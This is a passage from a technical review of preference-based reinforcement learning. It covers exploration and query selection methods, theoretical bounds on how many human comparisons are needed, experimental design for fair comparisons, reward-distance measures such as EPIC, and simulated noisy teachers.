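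The researchers also recruited 15 people, who each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE had the highest score on all five, including 257 on Breakout, where the next best method scored 154. For the arm tasks, OPRIDE retrained its value functions before every query, with more training each time. Reward and policy training took about an hour in total, so a person answering live might wait minutes between questions that take seconds to answer.

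### Asking about recent behaviour while exploring

The success of these methods seems to conflict with the evidence from Hu and colleagues that QPA works best on locomotion tasks when its queries cover only recent episodes. But in *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) report a navigation task where QPA did worse than their own method. Both methods started with the same four answers and learned to favour the upper left of the map. After 20 answers, QPA was still stuck there, while their method had found a route to the goal in the upper right.

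PB² trains three agents on one shared reward model. An anchor agent pursues only the learned reward. A classifier tries to tell from a state which agent visited it, and the other two agents earn a bonus for being easy to identify:

$$r^{\text{total}} = \hat r(s,a)+\lambda\ln q(i\mid s),$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct agent $i$. In the navigation task, $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the classifier can only guess among three agents, the added term is −0.55. If it is 90 per cent sure of the right one, the term is −0.05, so an agent gains 0.5 per step by going where the others do not.

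An agent gets this bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's. The program also switches the bonus off for a while after each refit so that all three agents can adapt to the new reward. The teacher then compares clips from different agents. These clips are current, reasonably good and easy to tell apart.

Driss and colleagues compared the methods with very few answers. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over five runs, and higher returns are better.

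| Task | Answers | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 4 | −211 ± 59 | −406 ± 165 | −324 ± 66 | −360 ± 79 |
| Navigation | 6 | −141 ± 49 | −285 ± 160 | −156 ± 41 | −205 ± 110 |
| Navigation | 8 | −179 ± 71 | −235 ± 155 | −196 ± 96 | −251 ± 82 |
| Navigation | 10 | −127 ± 19 | −112 ± 24 | −165 ± 71 | −147 ± 63 |
| Maze | 8 | 19 ± 4 | 31 ± 37 | 33 ± 31 | 36 ± 36 |
| Maze | 12 | 85 ± 45 | 64 ± 55 | 81 ± 63 | 58 ± 38 |
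| Maze | 16 | 132 ± 29 | 116 ± 19 | 91 ± 60 | 66 ± 39 |
| Maze | 20 | 146 ± 29 | 111 ± 14 | 98 ± 53 | 90 ± 50 |

In the navigation task, QPA was the worst of the four methods with four or six answers and the best with ten. Asking only about current behaviour seems riskiest when a few early answers can mislead the agent. The figures are noisy, though, and PB² did worse with eight answers than with six.

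RUNE trailed PEBBLE in six of the eight rows. A related experiment by Driss and colleagues suggests why. They trained three agents without the diversity bonus, each with its own reward model from an ensemble. On locomotion tasks, these agents did about as well as QPA, and in the navigation task the reward models soon became very similar. If all the models in RUNE's ensemble make the same mistake, its bonus is close to zero where the agent most needs to explore.

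Most of the conflict disappears when the choice of how the agent acts is separated from the choice of which clips to ask about. Hu and colleagues tested asking about random old clips, whereas PB² gets its variety from how the agent acts, so even its unusual clips are recent. A novelty bonus can work with QPA's rule in the same way, because any new behaviour the bonus prompts can appear in the next session's clips.

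The kind of task and the teacher's reliability matter too. On locomotion tasks, PB² and QPA performed about equally well with a teacher that made no mistakes. PB² did better when the teacher answered at random whenever two returns were within 10 per cent of each other. On Walker, PB² then earned about 750 and QPA about 400. PB²'s clips differed more, so fewer answers were random.

SENIOR's results are the hardest to reconcile with a strict rule of asking only about recent clips. It draws pairs from the whole replay buffer, yet it beat QPA on all six arm tasks. SENIOR filters its pairs for visible and distinct movement, whereas the old clips that Hu and colleagues tested were a random sample. Applying the same filter to only recent clips would show whether the clips' age matters, but the researchers did not test this.

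### How exploration fails

A bonus that never fades can keep the agent from finishing the task. RUNE's bonus should shrink where new answers bring the reward models into agreement. But the models stop changing after the last answer, so the agent keeps earning a bonus wherever they still disagree, as long as $\beta$ is above zero. You can detect this by recording the learned reward and the bonus separately. If the bonus stays high while the learned reward stalls, you can run the policy for a few episodes with $\beta$ set to zero.

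A bonus can also fade too soon. In the SENIOR comparison, PEBBLE's settings for opening a door were ten answers every 5,000 steps, so collecting 1,000 answers took about 500,000 steps. At RUNE's middle decay rate, $\beta$ falls to about a twenty-thousandth of its starting value after 100,000 steps, when four fifths of the answers are still to come. Tying the decay to the number of answers left would avoid this, and UBP2's switch after the last answer is a simple version of it.

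A map of the hand's positions, like the one for the door lock, shows whether the policy is exploring novelty that is irrelevant to the task, without using any human answers. If the hand stays away from the object that matters, the designer can calculate novelty from only the positions of the hand and the object instead of every number in the state.

On a physical robot, exploration can cause damage before the teacher has seen the behaviour. None of the experiments above let a real robot explore. Reversing the uncertainty bonus, so that the robot avoids uncertainty, is not a reliable way to make it cautious. When UBP2 was tested with a penalty on uncertainty, success fell from 86 to 51 per cent on pressing a coffee machine's button and from 78 to 31 per cent on opening a drawer. The researchers suspect that their uncertainty estimates guide exploration well but measure risk poorly. Hard limits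 on speed, force and working area are a safer basis for exploring on hardware. Where a mistake would be serious, the agent can explore in a simulator, or the teacher can compare recorded or imagined clips before the robot moves.

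## What can be proved about the number of queries

A proof covers every task that meets its assumptions, while experiments on a few simulated robots cannot show how a method will do on a new task. A proof can also show the minimum number of answers that any method would need. However, the assumptions are strict, and neural networks and human teachers usually don't meet them.

### Regret and query complexity

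Regret measures how much reward an agent misses while it learns. In each round the agent runs two policies, and the program may ask the teacher to compare the results. If the best possible policy earns 10 and the agent's two policies earn 6 and 8, the regret for that round is 4 + 2 = 6. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2V^*-V_t-V'_t\right),$$

where $V^*$ is the expected return of the best policy, and $V_t$ and $V'_t$ are those of the two policies in round $t$. An agent that never improves has regret proportional to $T$. If regret grows only like $\sqrt T$, the average per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so the agent's policies approach the best one.

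Query complexity is the number of answers an algorithm needs to reach a stated level of performance on the hardest task the assumptions allow. Regret measures poor behaviour during training, which matters on a physical robot but hardly at all in a simulator. Some results therefore give the number of answers needed to bring the final policy's return within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Most of the proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, that the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that some algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. The teacher usually compares whole episodes instead of short clips.

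The bounds also depend on a number $\kappa$, which is larger when the most one-sided comparisons are less informative. It is defined as $\kappa = 1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the teacher prefers the better episode when the gap in summed reward is as large as the task allows. If the largest gap is 1, $\kappa$ is about 5. If it is 10, $\kappa$ is about 22,000, because the teacher almost always prefers the better episode whether the gap is 9 or 10, so the answers do little to distinguish the two.

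### How answers narrow down the reward

Let $\theta$ be the true feature weights, $\hat\theta$ the current estimate, and $x$ the difference between the features of the two episodes in a query. The predicted answer depends only on $\theta\cdot x$, so an answer carries information about the weights only in the direction of $x$. The program keeps a record of the directions it has asked about in the matrix

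$$V=\lambda I+\sum x x^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all answered queries and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. With high probability, the true weights lie in the confidence set

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top V(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\beta^2.$$

This is an ellipse for two weights and an ellipsoid for more. The radius $\beta$ increases with $\kappa$ and $d$, but only very slowly with the number of answers.

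Suppose a walking robot's reward has one unknown weight for speed and one for smoothness, with $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=2$. The teacher answers 99 queries in which the episodes differ by one unit of speed and are equally smooth. $V$ then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The answers determine the speed weight to within $2/\sqrt{100}=0.2$, but the smoothness weight is still known only to within 2, the same as before the first query. Splitting the 99 queries evenly between the two features would have determined both weights to within about 0.28.

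The unknown direction can combine several features. If the robot always loses one unit of smoothness when it gains one unit of speed, it can learn the difference between the two weights from the answers, but not their sum. No query about the existing episodes can determine the sum. The robot has to find a way of moving that changes speed and smoothness separately, so exploring and choosing queries are parts of one problem.

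The confidence set also limits how many informative queries there can be. The uncertainty about a query is $u=\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1}x}$, and the answer multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1+u^2$. A larger determinant means a smaller ellipsoid. If $\lambda$ is 1 and no $x$ is longer than 1, then $n$ answers can raise the determinant to at most $(1+n/d)^d$. If every query had an uncertainty of at least $u$, it follows that

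$$(1+u^2)^n\le(1+n/d)^d.$$

For two features and $u=0.1$, $n$ is at most about 1,300, whatever the order of the queries. Halving $u$ roughly quadruples the limit, which is why most of the bounds below contain $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### Asking only when the reward gap is uncertain

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, use random noise both to explore and to decide when to ask. In each round, their program:

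1. fits the reward weights to the answers so far;
2. adds random noise to the weights, with the most noise in the directions that the answers have covered least, and adds noise to its estimates of future return;
3. computes the best policy for these noisy estimates, which leads the agent to try behaviour that might turn out to be good;
4. runs this policy and the previous round's policy once each;
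5. draws pairs of reward models from the same noise distribution and asks the teacher only if their predictions of the reward gap differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on average.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The program asks the teacher about a pair if two typical models predict gaps of 1.5 and −0.5, but not if they predict 1.2 and 1.1. The rule measures uncertainty about reward, which is not quite the same as uncertainty about the answer. The program therefore skips a pair when both models predict a gap close to zero, although the teacher would then be about equally likely to give either answer. It asks when the predictions are 8 and 12, although both models give the same answer a probability above 99.9 per cent.

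Up to constant and logarithmic factors, Wu and Sun prove that

$$\text{Regret}_T\lesssim\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T+d^3H^{5/2}g\sqrt T+d^{17/2}H^{11/2}g^3,\qquad \text{Queries}_T\lesssim\frac{d^4g^4}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $g=\sqrt{\kappa+B^2}$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the length of the true weight vector. The first term in the regret comes from skipping queries and is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round. Under the assumptions, skipping therefore adds little regret if $\varepsilon$ is small.

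If $T$ and $\varepsilon$ were the only factors, 10,000 rounds with $\varepsilon=0.1$ would take about 100 queries and give an average regret of about 0.1 per round. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the average regret would fall to about 0.01, but the program would make a query in every round.

No algorithm can achieve a better trade-off between regret and queries in the worst case. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that any algorithm whose regret grows like $\sqrt T$ must, on some task, ask a number of queries proportional to $T$. Their proof uses a special case in which the agent chooses one action per round, so the limit applies to the general problem as well.

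Tasks need the most queries when the best action is only slightly better than the others. Suppose there are 10 actions and the best wins 50.5 per cent of its comparisons. Distinguishing that from a fair coin takes about 10,000 answers for each action, or 100,000 in total. The proposed algorithm stops asking once only one action could still be the best, and the upper bound on its queries is inversely proportional to the square of the best action's lead over 50 per cent. If the best action wins 60 per cent of the time, its lead is 20 times as large and the bound is about 400 times smaller.

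Wu and Sun also cover non-linear rewards. That version samples a reward model and a dynamics model from their posterior distributions given the data so far, instead of adding noise to weights. Its guarantee replaces $d$ with the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which no answer is determined by the earlier ones. The guarantee holds on average over tasks drawn from a known distribution instead of for every task, and its query bound also grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

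Both versions compare the latest policy with the one before it. Wu and Sun recommend this over drawing both episodes from one policy, because a nearly deterministic policy produces similar episodes.

### Exploring first and asking afterwards

*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) completely separates collecting episodes from asking a person to compare them. Its method, REGIME, first learns how the environment responds, without any human feedback. It then repeatedly looks for the two policies whose expected features differ most in the directions it has covered least, and runs each pair once. After all the episodes have been collected, a person compares them. The program then fits the reward to all the answers together and computes a policy.

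The number of answers needed for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is on the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The full bound also grows with the size of the features and weights and with the fifth power of the episode length, but it does not depend on the number of states or actions. An earlier algorithm needed as many answers as pairs of episodes, on the order of $(S^2Ad+\kappa^2d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. REGIME needs about as many episodes but far fewer answers. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 features and a $\kappa$ of 5, the expression for episodes is about 40,000 times as large as the one for answers.

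This result can be reconciled with the 2017 experiments, in which asking every question at the start worked badly, because those early clips came from a nearly random policy, whereas REGIME explores every direction in which any policy could make a difference. The LEMUR agents, which did well on queries about exploratory behaviour alone, are closer to what the theorem describes. Asking after exploration also lets several people answer at once and allows the same episodes to be used for other tasks.

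Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that finding the two policies is computationally intractable in general, even for a small environment whose behaviour the program knows exactly. REGIME's guarantee therefore shows how few answers could be enough, but gives no practical way to collect the episodes.

The factor $\kappa$ is another problem, because it grows exponentially with the largest total reward of an episode. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by asking people to compare two actions in the same state. The exponential then depends on how much reward a single wrong action can lose. If an episode's total reward can reach 10 but no single mistake loses more than 1, $\kappa$ falls from about 22,000 to about 5. However, the person must now judge how each action would turn out if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards, which is much harder than comparing two outcomes they can watch.

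### Choosing from a batch

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give a method that a program can run and that combines random exploration with a deliberate choice of queries. As in Wu and Sun's algorithm, the agent trains on reward weights with added noise. The program collects pairs of episodes, without asking the teacher about them, until together they would raise the determinant of $V$ by a chosen factor, $1+C$. It then picks queries one at a time, each time taking the pair that raises the determinant most. Statisticians call this D-optimal design. It stops picking when the determinant is as large as it would be if the teacher had judged every pair once.

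In the walking robot example, $V$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and $C=1$. The next 18 pairs differ only in speed, and the 19th differs only in smoothness. Together they would raise the determinant from 100 to 118 × 2 = 236, which is more than double, so the batch ends. Asking about the smoothness pair once instead raises the determinant to 200, and asking again raises it to 300, so two answers exceed the target of 236 that all 19 would have reached.

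The regret is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{(1+C)\,\kappa\,d^3\,T\,\log^3(dT/\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Waiting for batches costs only the factor $\sqrt{1+C}$. The number of batches grows only logarithmically with $T$. With 10 features no longer than 1, $\lambda=C=1$ and 10,000 rounds, there are at most about 100 batches. The theorem does not promise fewer queries, and Sekhari and colleagues' result rules out such a promise for every task.

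In another version, the program explores during training without trying to earn reward. It needs on the order of $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ answers to produce a final policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This bound has one more factor of $d$ than REGIME's and one fewer of $\kappa$, so it is better when $\kappa$ is larger than the number of features $d$.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their methods on balancing a pole on a simulated cart. A scripted teacher answered at most 150 queries, and they ran each method ten times. All versions performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. The version with D-optimal design made significantly fewer queries than those that asked about every pair, and reached the highest performance. Pure exploration also produced a good final policy, although behaviour during training was poor.

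This is encouraging but weak evidence for the selection rule, because the task is easy and the comparison did not include an agent that queried an equally small random sample of pairs.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives theoretical support for an idea like the one behind *OPRIDE*. It proves that some methods that favour uncertain options explore inefficiently, and proposes targeting the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. The proof covers only single choices, not sequences of actions.

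### Rewards that are smooth instead of linear

Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, assume that the reward and the environment's behaviour vary smoothly, instead of assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. They define smoothness using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. Their program explores with random noise and makes one query in every episode. They prove that the average regret tends to zero and that the computing time stays manageable.

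The rate can be extremely slow. It depends on $b=1+2\nu/m$, where $\nu$ measures smoothness and $m$ is how many numbers describe a state and action. After $K$ episodes, the slower of the two terms in the bound makes average regret fall like

$$K^{-(b-1)^2/(2b(b+1))}.$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the average regret multiplies the number of answers as follows:

| Setting | Answers multiplied by |
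|---|---|
| Linear reward, average regret falling like $1/\sqrt K$ | 4 |
| Kernel with $\nu=2.5$, 2 numbers | 33 |
| Kernel with $\nu=2.5$, 14 numbers | more than $10^{15}$ |

A one-legged robot can easily need 14 numbers. The figures come from an upper bound, and Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could beat it. The figures still show how much of the efficiency in the linear theorems comes from knowing the right features in advance.

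### Teachers who depart from the model

Systematic departures from the Bradley-Terry model are more serious than random mistakes at a known rate. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume that $M$ teachers judge every pair and that each teacher's answer probabilities depart from the ideal ones by at most $\omega$ in total over $K$ episodes. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

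$$\max\left(\sqrt{K/M},\ \omega\right).$$

In this result, regret measures how often the agent's behaviour would win a comparison with a fixed reference policy. With 10,000 episodes and $\omega = 10$, one teacher gives a limit of about 100, and 100 teachers lower it to 10. Adding more teachers doesn't help, because $\omega$ is then the larger term.

If each teacher instead departs by 0.05 per episode, $\omega$ is 500 and keeps growing with the number of episodes. In the worst case, the average regret then cannot fall below roughly 0.05, however many answers the teachers give. A program that treats such answers as unbiased can do much worse, with regret on the order of $\omega\sqrt K$. Even with $\omega=10$, that is 1,000 instead of 100. Shi and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids this by putting less weight on the comparisons for which its estimates are least certain.

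*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on learning from feedback that is wrong in some fraction of situations. Choosing queries cleverly does not remove this limit unless the program can tell where the teacher is unreliable. The paper shows that the limit disappears if the program can reliably send queries to those situations. If 2 per cent of situations are affected, random sampling finds one about every 50 draws.

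### Why the bounds do not give a budget

Putting numbers into the formulas gives query totals that are impractical as budgets. The totals in the table are for 10 features and a final policy within a tenth of the largest reward gap, with every constant, logarithm and other factor set to 1.

| Largest gap | $\kappa$ | REGIME, $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Random exploration, $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
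|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 260,000 | 510,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 9 million | 600,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 49 billion | 22 million |

QPA learned a walking policy from 100 answers, using a reward model with thousands of weights. The bounds cover the hardest task that fits their assumptions, and walking is evidently much easier. The bounds are more useful for showing how the number of answers scales within one method, where halving the acceptable error takes about four times as many. That rate depends on the goal, since *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes better rates for language models, where training penalises departures from a starting policy.

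The features of a neural reward model can also shift when it is refit, and a matrix of past directions then no longer describes what the model has learned. In the linear theory the features are fixed, so an answer about speed permanently narrows the range of possible speed weights. The planning assumption fails too, because PPO and SAC can get stuck on a poor policy even when the reward is correct.

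Asking a person the same question twice is less useful than the theory assumes. In the walking-robot example, the program asked about the same pair twice and counted the answers as independent. A person who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it, including any mistake. A team that uses D-optimal design with human teachers should therefore remove each pair from the batch once someone has judged it.

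Mathematicians may soon tighten some of these results. The revised version of *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) improves both an upper and a lower bound on regret, using GPT-6-Astra and other AI models. Tighter bounds would bring the totals down, but a team would still have to estimate the number of features, the teacher's consistency and $\kappa$ to turn them into a query budget.

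## Measuring whether a method saves feedback

Theory cannot yet predict how many answers a task needs, so any claim that a method saves answers needs experimental evidence. In a convincing experiment, researchers train agents with the new method and an older one at several feedback budgets and compare the results. The comparison can easily mislead, because an agent's performance also depends on who answers the queries, how long the agent trains, how carefully someone tuned the method, and luck.

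### Running a fair comparison

1. Choose the task, the teacher and the target performance before seeing any results. Train some agents on the true reward to provide a reference.
2. Test at least four budgets, each double the last, such as 175, 350, 700 and 1,400 answers. Train new agents for each budget. An agent halfway through a 1,400-answer run is no substitute for one with a budget of 700, because it has had less training by the time it has 700 answers.
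3. Give both methods the same clip length and the same number of environment steps, counting any exploration before the first query.
4. Try equally many settings for each method, then report fresh runs with the chosen settings. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned every method separately for each task. Tuning only the new method can create a lead by chance, as it may have done for RUNE.
5. Remove hints about the task that do not come from the teacher. The standard versions of some simulated robotics tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal. For *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the answers.
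6. Run each method at least ten times at each budget, and publish the final score of every run.

The last step rules out reporting the best score an agent reached during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compares two algorithms for learning Atari games from little experience, CURL and DER. CURL had appeared to beat DER, but its published scores were the best reached during training. When the researchers scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results.

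### Normalised return and success rate

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so B-Pref divides each one by a reference:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the agent trained on answers}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the true reward}}.$$

A normalised return of 0.8 means that the agent earned 80 per cent of what the reference agent earned. This value depends on how good the reference is. Suppose an agent earns 540, while agents trained on the true reward earn 600 with PPO and 900 with SAC. The normalised return is 0.9 against PPO and 0.6 against SAC. The ratio is also meaningless when returns are negative. For example, an agent that earns −200 against a reference of −100 gets a value of 2, although it did worse.

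A value above 1 can be a real result. Christiano and colleagues' agents, trained with 1,400 scripted answers, did slightly better on the robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually came just before a high true reward.

For robot-arm tasks, researchers usually report the success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. This is easy to understand, but an arm that almost opens a drawer scores the same as one that never touches it. Two methods that both reach 100 per cent may also differ in speed or smoothness. The rate is imprecise when there are few test attempts. If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20, the small number of attempts alone leaves an uncertainty of about 18 percentage points in either direction.

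### Why "twice as efficient" needs a target

Suppose two invented methods achieve these normalised returns:

| Answers | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 350 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 700 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1,400 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Method A reaches 80 per cent of the reference return with 700 answers, and method B needs 1,400. At 4 seconds per answer, A saves a person about 47 minutes, and its designers could call it twice as efficient. But both methods need 350 answers to reach 50 per cent, so A saves nothing at that level. For a target of 35 per cent, B is the better choice. For 90 per cent, the saving is unknown, because B did not reach that level with any budget tested.

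A claim about efficiency therefore needs a target return, set at a level where the agent would be useful. Comparing returns at a single budget cannot show how many answers a method saves. With 700 answers, A leads B by 0.15, and B needs another 700 to catch up only because it improves so slowly. If B had reached 0.80 with 800 answers, A would have saved only 100 answers with the same lead.

### What five runs can show

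Suppose that the returns in the table are averages over five runs, and that the standard deviation between runs is 0.15. This is realistic, since QPA's on Walker was about 0.14 of the reference return. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an average of five runs is

$$\bar x \pm 2.78\,\frac{0.15}{\sqrt 5} = \bar x \pm 0.19.$$

A's true average with 700 answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.99. Its lead over B is 0.15, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.37. B gains 0.15 each time the budget doubles, so dividing A's lead by 0.15 gives the number of doublings B would need to match A. A lead of 0.15 is one doubling, or a twofold saving, but across the interval the saving could be more than fivefold, or A could need nearly 40 per cent more answers than B.

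With ten runs of each method, the interval for the lead shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.29. An experiment needs about 17 runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of 0.15. Detecting a lead of 0.05 with the same probability takes about 140 runs of each, which few laboratories would have the resources to do.

Reinforcement learning has had this problem for years, even without human feedback. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined nine algorithms on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes Walker and Quadruped. They found that most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to improve on, and concluded that many of the reported gains were spurious.

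### The interquartile mean

Combining scores from several tasks gives a more precise overall result than any single task. A few unusual scores can strongly affect the mean, while the median barely changes even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all the scores. With five runs on each of four tasks, that is the middle ten of the 20 scores. In their Atari experiments, detecting a given improvement took far fewer runs with the interquartile mean than with the median.

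The interquartile mean can also hide a complete failure. If an agent always succeeds on three of the four tasks and always fails on the fourth, its average success rate is 75 per cent but its interquartile mean is 100 per cent. A team that needs a dependable robot should also look at the worst runs.

A stratified bootstrap can provide an interval for the result. It draws five runs at random from the five on each task, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the means form the interval. On 26 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that these intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The method is less useful for a single task with few runs because there are few scores to draw from.

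### Comparing reward functions directly

A good return does not prove that the reward model is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who likes place A best, then B, then C. An agent that has learned the order A, C, B still goes to A. If something later blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the worst choice. A poor return can be misleading too, because the learning algorithm may have failed to learn from a correct reward.

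The EPIC distance compares two reward functions without training a policy. It ignores differences that cannot change which policy is best, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number or adding potential shaping. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. If $\Phi$ is higher near a goal, the agent gains reward for approaching the goal and loses it for retreating.

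The calculation first removes any shaping from each reward function. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The adjusted reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m.$$

If shaping raises the reward for every move out of $s$, it raises $m(s)$ by the same amount, and the two cancel. The calculation then finds the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen set of moves, and converts it into a distance:

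$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

In a simulated maze, a reward model trained on comparisons had a distance of 0.06 from the true reward. Over nine runs, policies trained on it did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Two reward models learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.40 and 0.89, and policies trained on them did much worse.

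The choice of moves can greatly change the measured distance. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a false goal behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on an expert's moves, which never went near the false goal, but 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random moves. Policies trained on Mirage did very badly, yet anyone who measured the distance only on expert moves would have approved it.

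EPIC also evaluates the reward model on random combinations of states and actions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that many of these are unlike the model's training data, so its outputs for them can be inaccurate. Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on how much return an agent can lose when the distance is small, but the limit is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, the limit is uninformative unless the distance is below 0.125. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, so a small distance does not always ensure good behaviour as judged by the environment's reward.

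The distance also requires a known true reward, so researchers can normally use it only with scripted teachers. It is useful as a second measurement to check whether a poorly performing agent has a poor reward model, but it cannot replace the return.

### B-Pref's scripted teachers

B-Pref's scripted teachers imitate some human weaknesses. For a clip of $H$ steps with true rewards $r_t$, the teacher's weighted total is

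$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t,$$

and its chance of preferring clip 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model with an added factor $\beta$:

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_1-G_2)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ controls how consistently the teacher chooses the clip with the higher total. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it becomes perfectly consistent. Each of the five flawed teachers differs from the exact one in a single setting:

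| Teacher | Setting changed | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none; $\beta\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$ | always names the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | $\beta=1$ | makes more errors when the clips are close |
| Mistake | 10 per cent error rate | reverses one answer in ten, however obvious |
| Skip | minimum reward | discards a pair if both clips are poor |
| Equal | minimum difference | declares a tie if the clips are close |
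| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | gives more weight to the end of the clip |

In a 50-step clip, Myopic gives the last ten steps about 65 per cent of the total weight. The first step gets less than 1 per cent of the last step's weight.

Stoc's reliability depends on the scale of the rewards. If two clips' total rewards differ by 1, it picks the better clip 73 per cent of the time. If every reward were multiplied by ten, the difference would be 10 and Stoc would make about one error in 22,000 answers. Results with Stoc on two tasks are therefore comparable only if the differences in total reward between clips are of similar size in both.

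Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO with all six teachers on two locomotion and two robot-arm tasks, using ten runs each. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. A method that saves answers with an exact teacher may therefore save far fewer with a person who makes errors.

The researchers also tried training the reward model as though a tenth of the answers were random, as in the 2017 method. With 500 answers from Mistake on Walker, this helped only slightly across five runs.

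B-Pref has other limits. The agents read joint positions and speeds instead of learning from images, and the true rewards are frequent. Each flawed teacher has only one weakness, while a person may have several. Later researchers have adapted the teachers to other kinds of feedback. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) rewrites all five weaknesses for people who judge one clip at a time.

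### Mistakes that depend on the clips

Unlike a person, the Mistake teacher gets obvious pairs wrong as often as difficult ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the error rate fixed and varied which pairs the teacher got wrong. They tested RIME, a method that filters out or reverses answers that strongly contradict the reward model. The table gives average returns and standard deviations on Cheetah over five runs.

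| Which pairs the teacher gets wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 ± 84 | 555 ± 79 | 473 ± 83 | 309 ± 102 |
| Pairs with similar states and actions | 585 ± 81 | 568 ± 64 | 381 ± 106 | 270 ± 161 |
| Pairs the reward model finds closest | 550 ± 222 | 455 ± 136 | 182 ± 114 | 2 ± 5 |
| A mixture of the last two | 562 ± 89 | 508 ± 124 | 295 ± 132 | 0 ± 0 |

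At an error rate of 30 per cent, errors on the pairs that the reward model rated closest cut the return by more than half compared with random errors. RIME has trouble detecting these errors because they don't contradict a confident prediction by the reward model. Entropy sampling favours these pairs, so it could make the problem worse if the teacher finds them hard to judge. On Walker, however, these errors did no more harm than random ones, and on Quadruped most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

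Mistakes about nearly identical clips can be almost harmless. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the teacher for balancing a pole on a cart. It got 46 per cent of its answers wrong, mostly on similar images, but the agent still achieved a return of −201. When the same share of errors was random, the return was −2,237, so a teacher's error rate alone is a poor measure of its usefulness.

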